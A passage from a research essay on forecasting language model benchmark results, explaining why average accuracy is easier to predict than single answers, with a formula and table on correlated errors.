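Each classifier needs results from the same language model on other questions, so these forecasts extend to new questions but not from small models to large ones. Zhou and colleagues also plotted how abilities grow with the number of parameters. One could extrapolate a larger model's abilities from this trend and then predict its answers to single questions, but this would probably assume, as item response theory does, that greater ability never makes an answer worse.

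### Why averages are easier to forecast

Forecasts of benchmark averages, such as those of Krajewski and colleagues, are often accurate to within a few points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that extrapolates from a model's earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network assumes no particular curve, so it can fit tasks on which accuracy levels off or falls. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* gives 95% prediction intervals for the scores of models left out of the fit, and nearly all of them contained the actual score.

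An average can be right while the forecasts for single questions are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. How well they cancel depends on how much the questions share the same errors. Suppose the errors average zero, have a standard deviation of s, and have a correlation of ρ between any two of N questions. The standard deviation of the error in the average is then

s · √((1 − ρ)/N + ρ).

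The table shows the result when s is 30 percentage points.

| Questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | 9.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 9.5 points |

If the errors are independent, adding questions can make the average as accurate as desired. With a correlation ρ of even 0.01, the typical error can't fall below 3 points, however many questions are added. A typical error of 2 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions would mean that ρ was only about 0.003. Forecasts can therefore be this accurate despite large errors on single questions, as long as those errors are almost uncorrelated.

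They are sometimes related. A grader that rejects a model's way of writing numbers affects many questions at once, and so does a training run in which the model fails to learn a skill, as happened in some runs of the counting experiment.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among wrong options do not "average out", because accuracy is not a linear function of probability. They are right that the average probability of the right option does not determine average accuracy. But a forecaster may only need to know how many questions have a wrong option that is more probable than the right one, not which questions these are. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.4 on each of 1,000 questions, and each question independently has a 50% chance of having a more probable wrong option. Expected accuracy is then 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If that chance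 stays the same or changes smoothly with scale, smaller models are enough to forecast average accuracy, even though each single answer remains uncertain. A change that affects many questions in the same direction, such as a growing preference for longer options, would undermine forecasts of both average accuracy and single answers.
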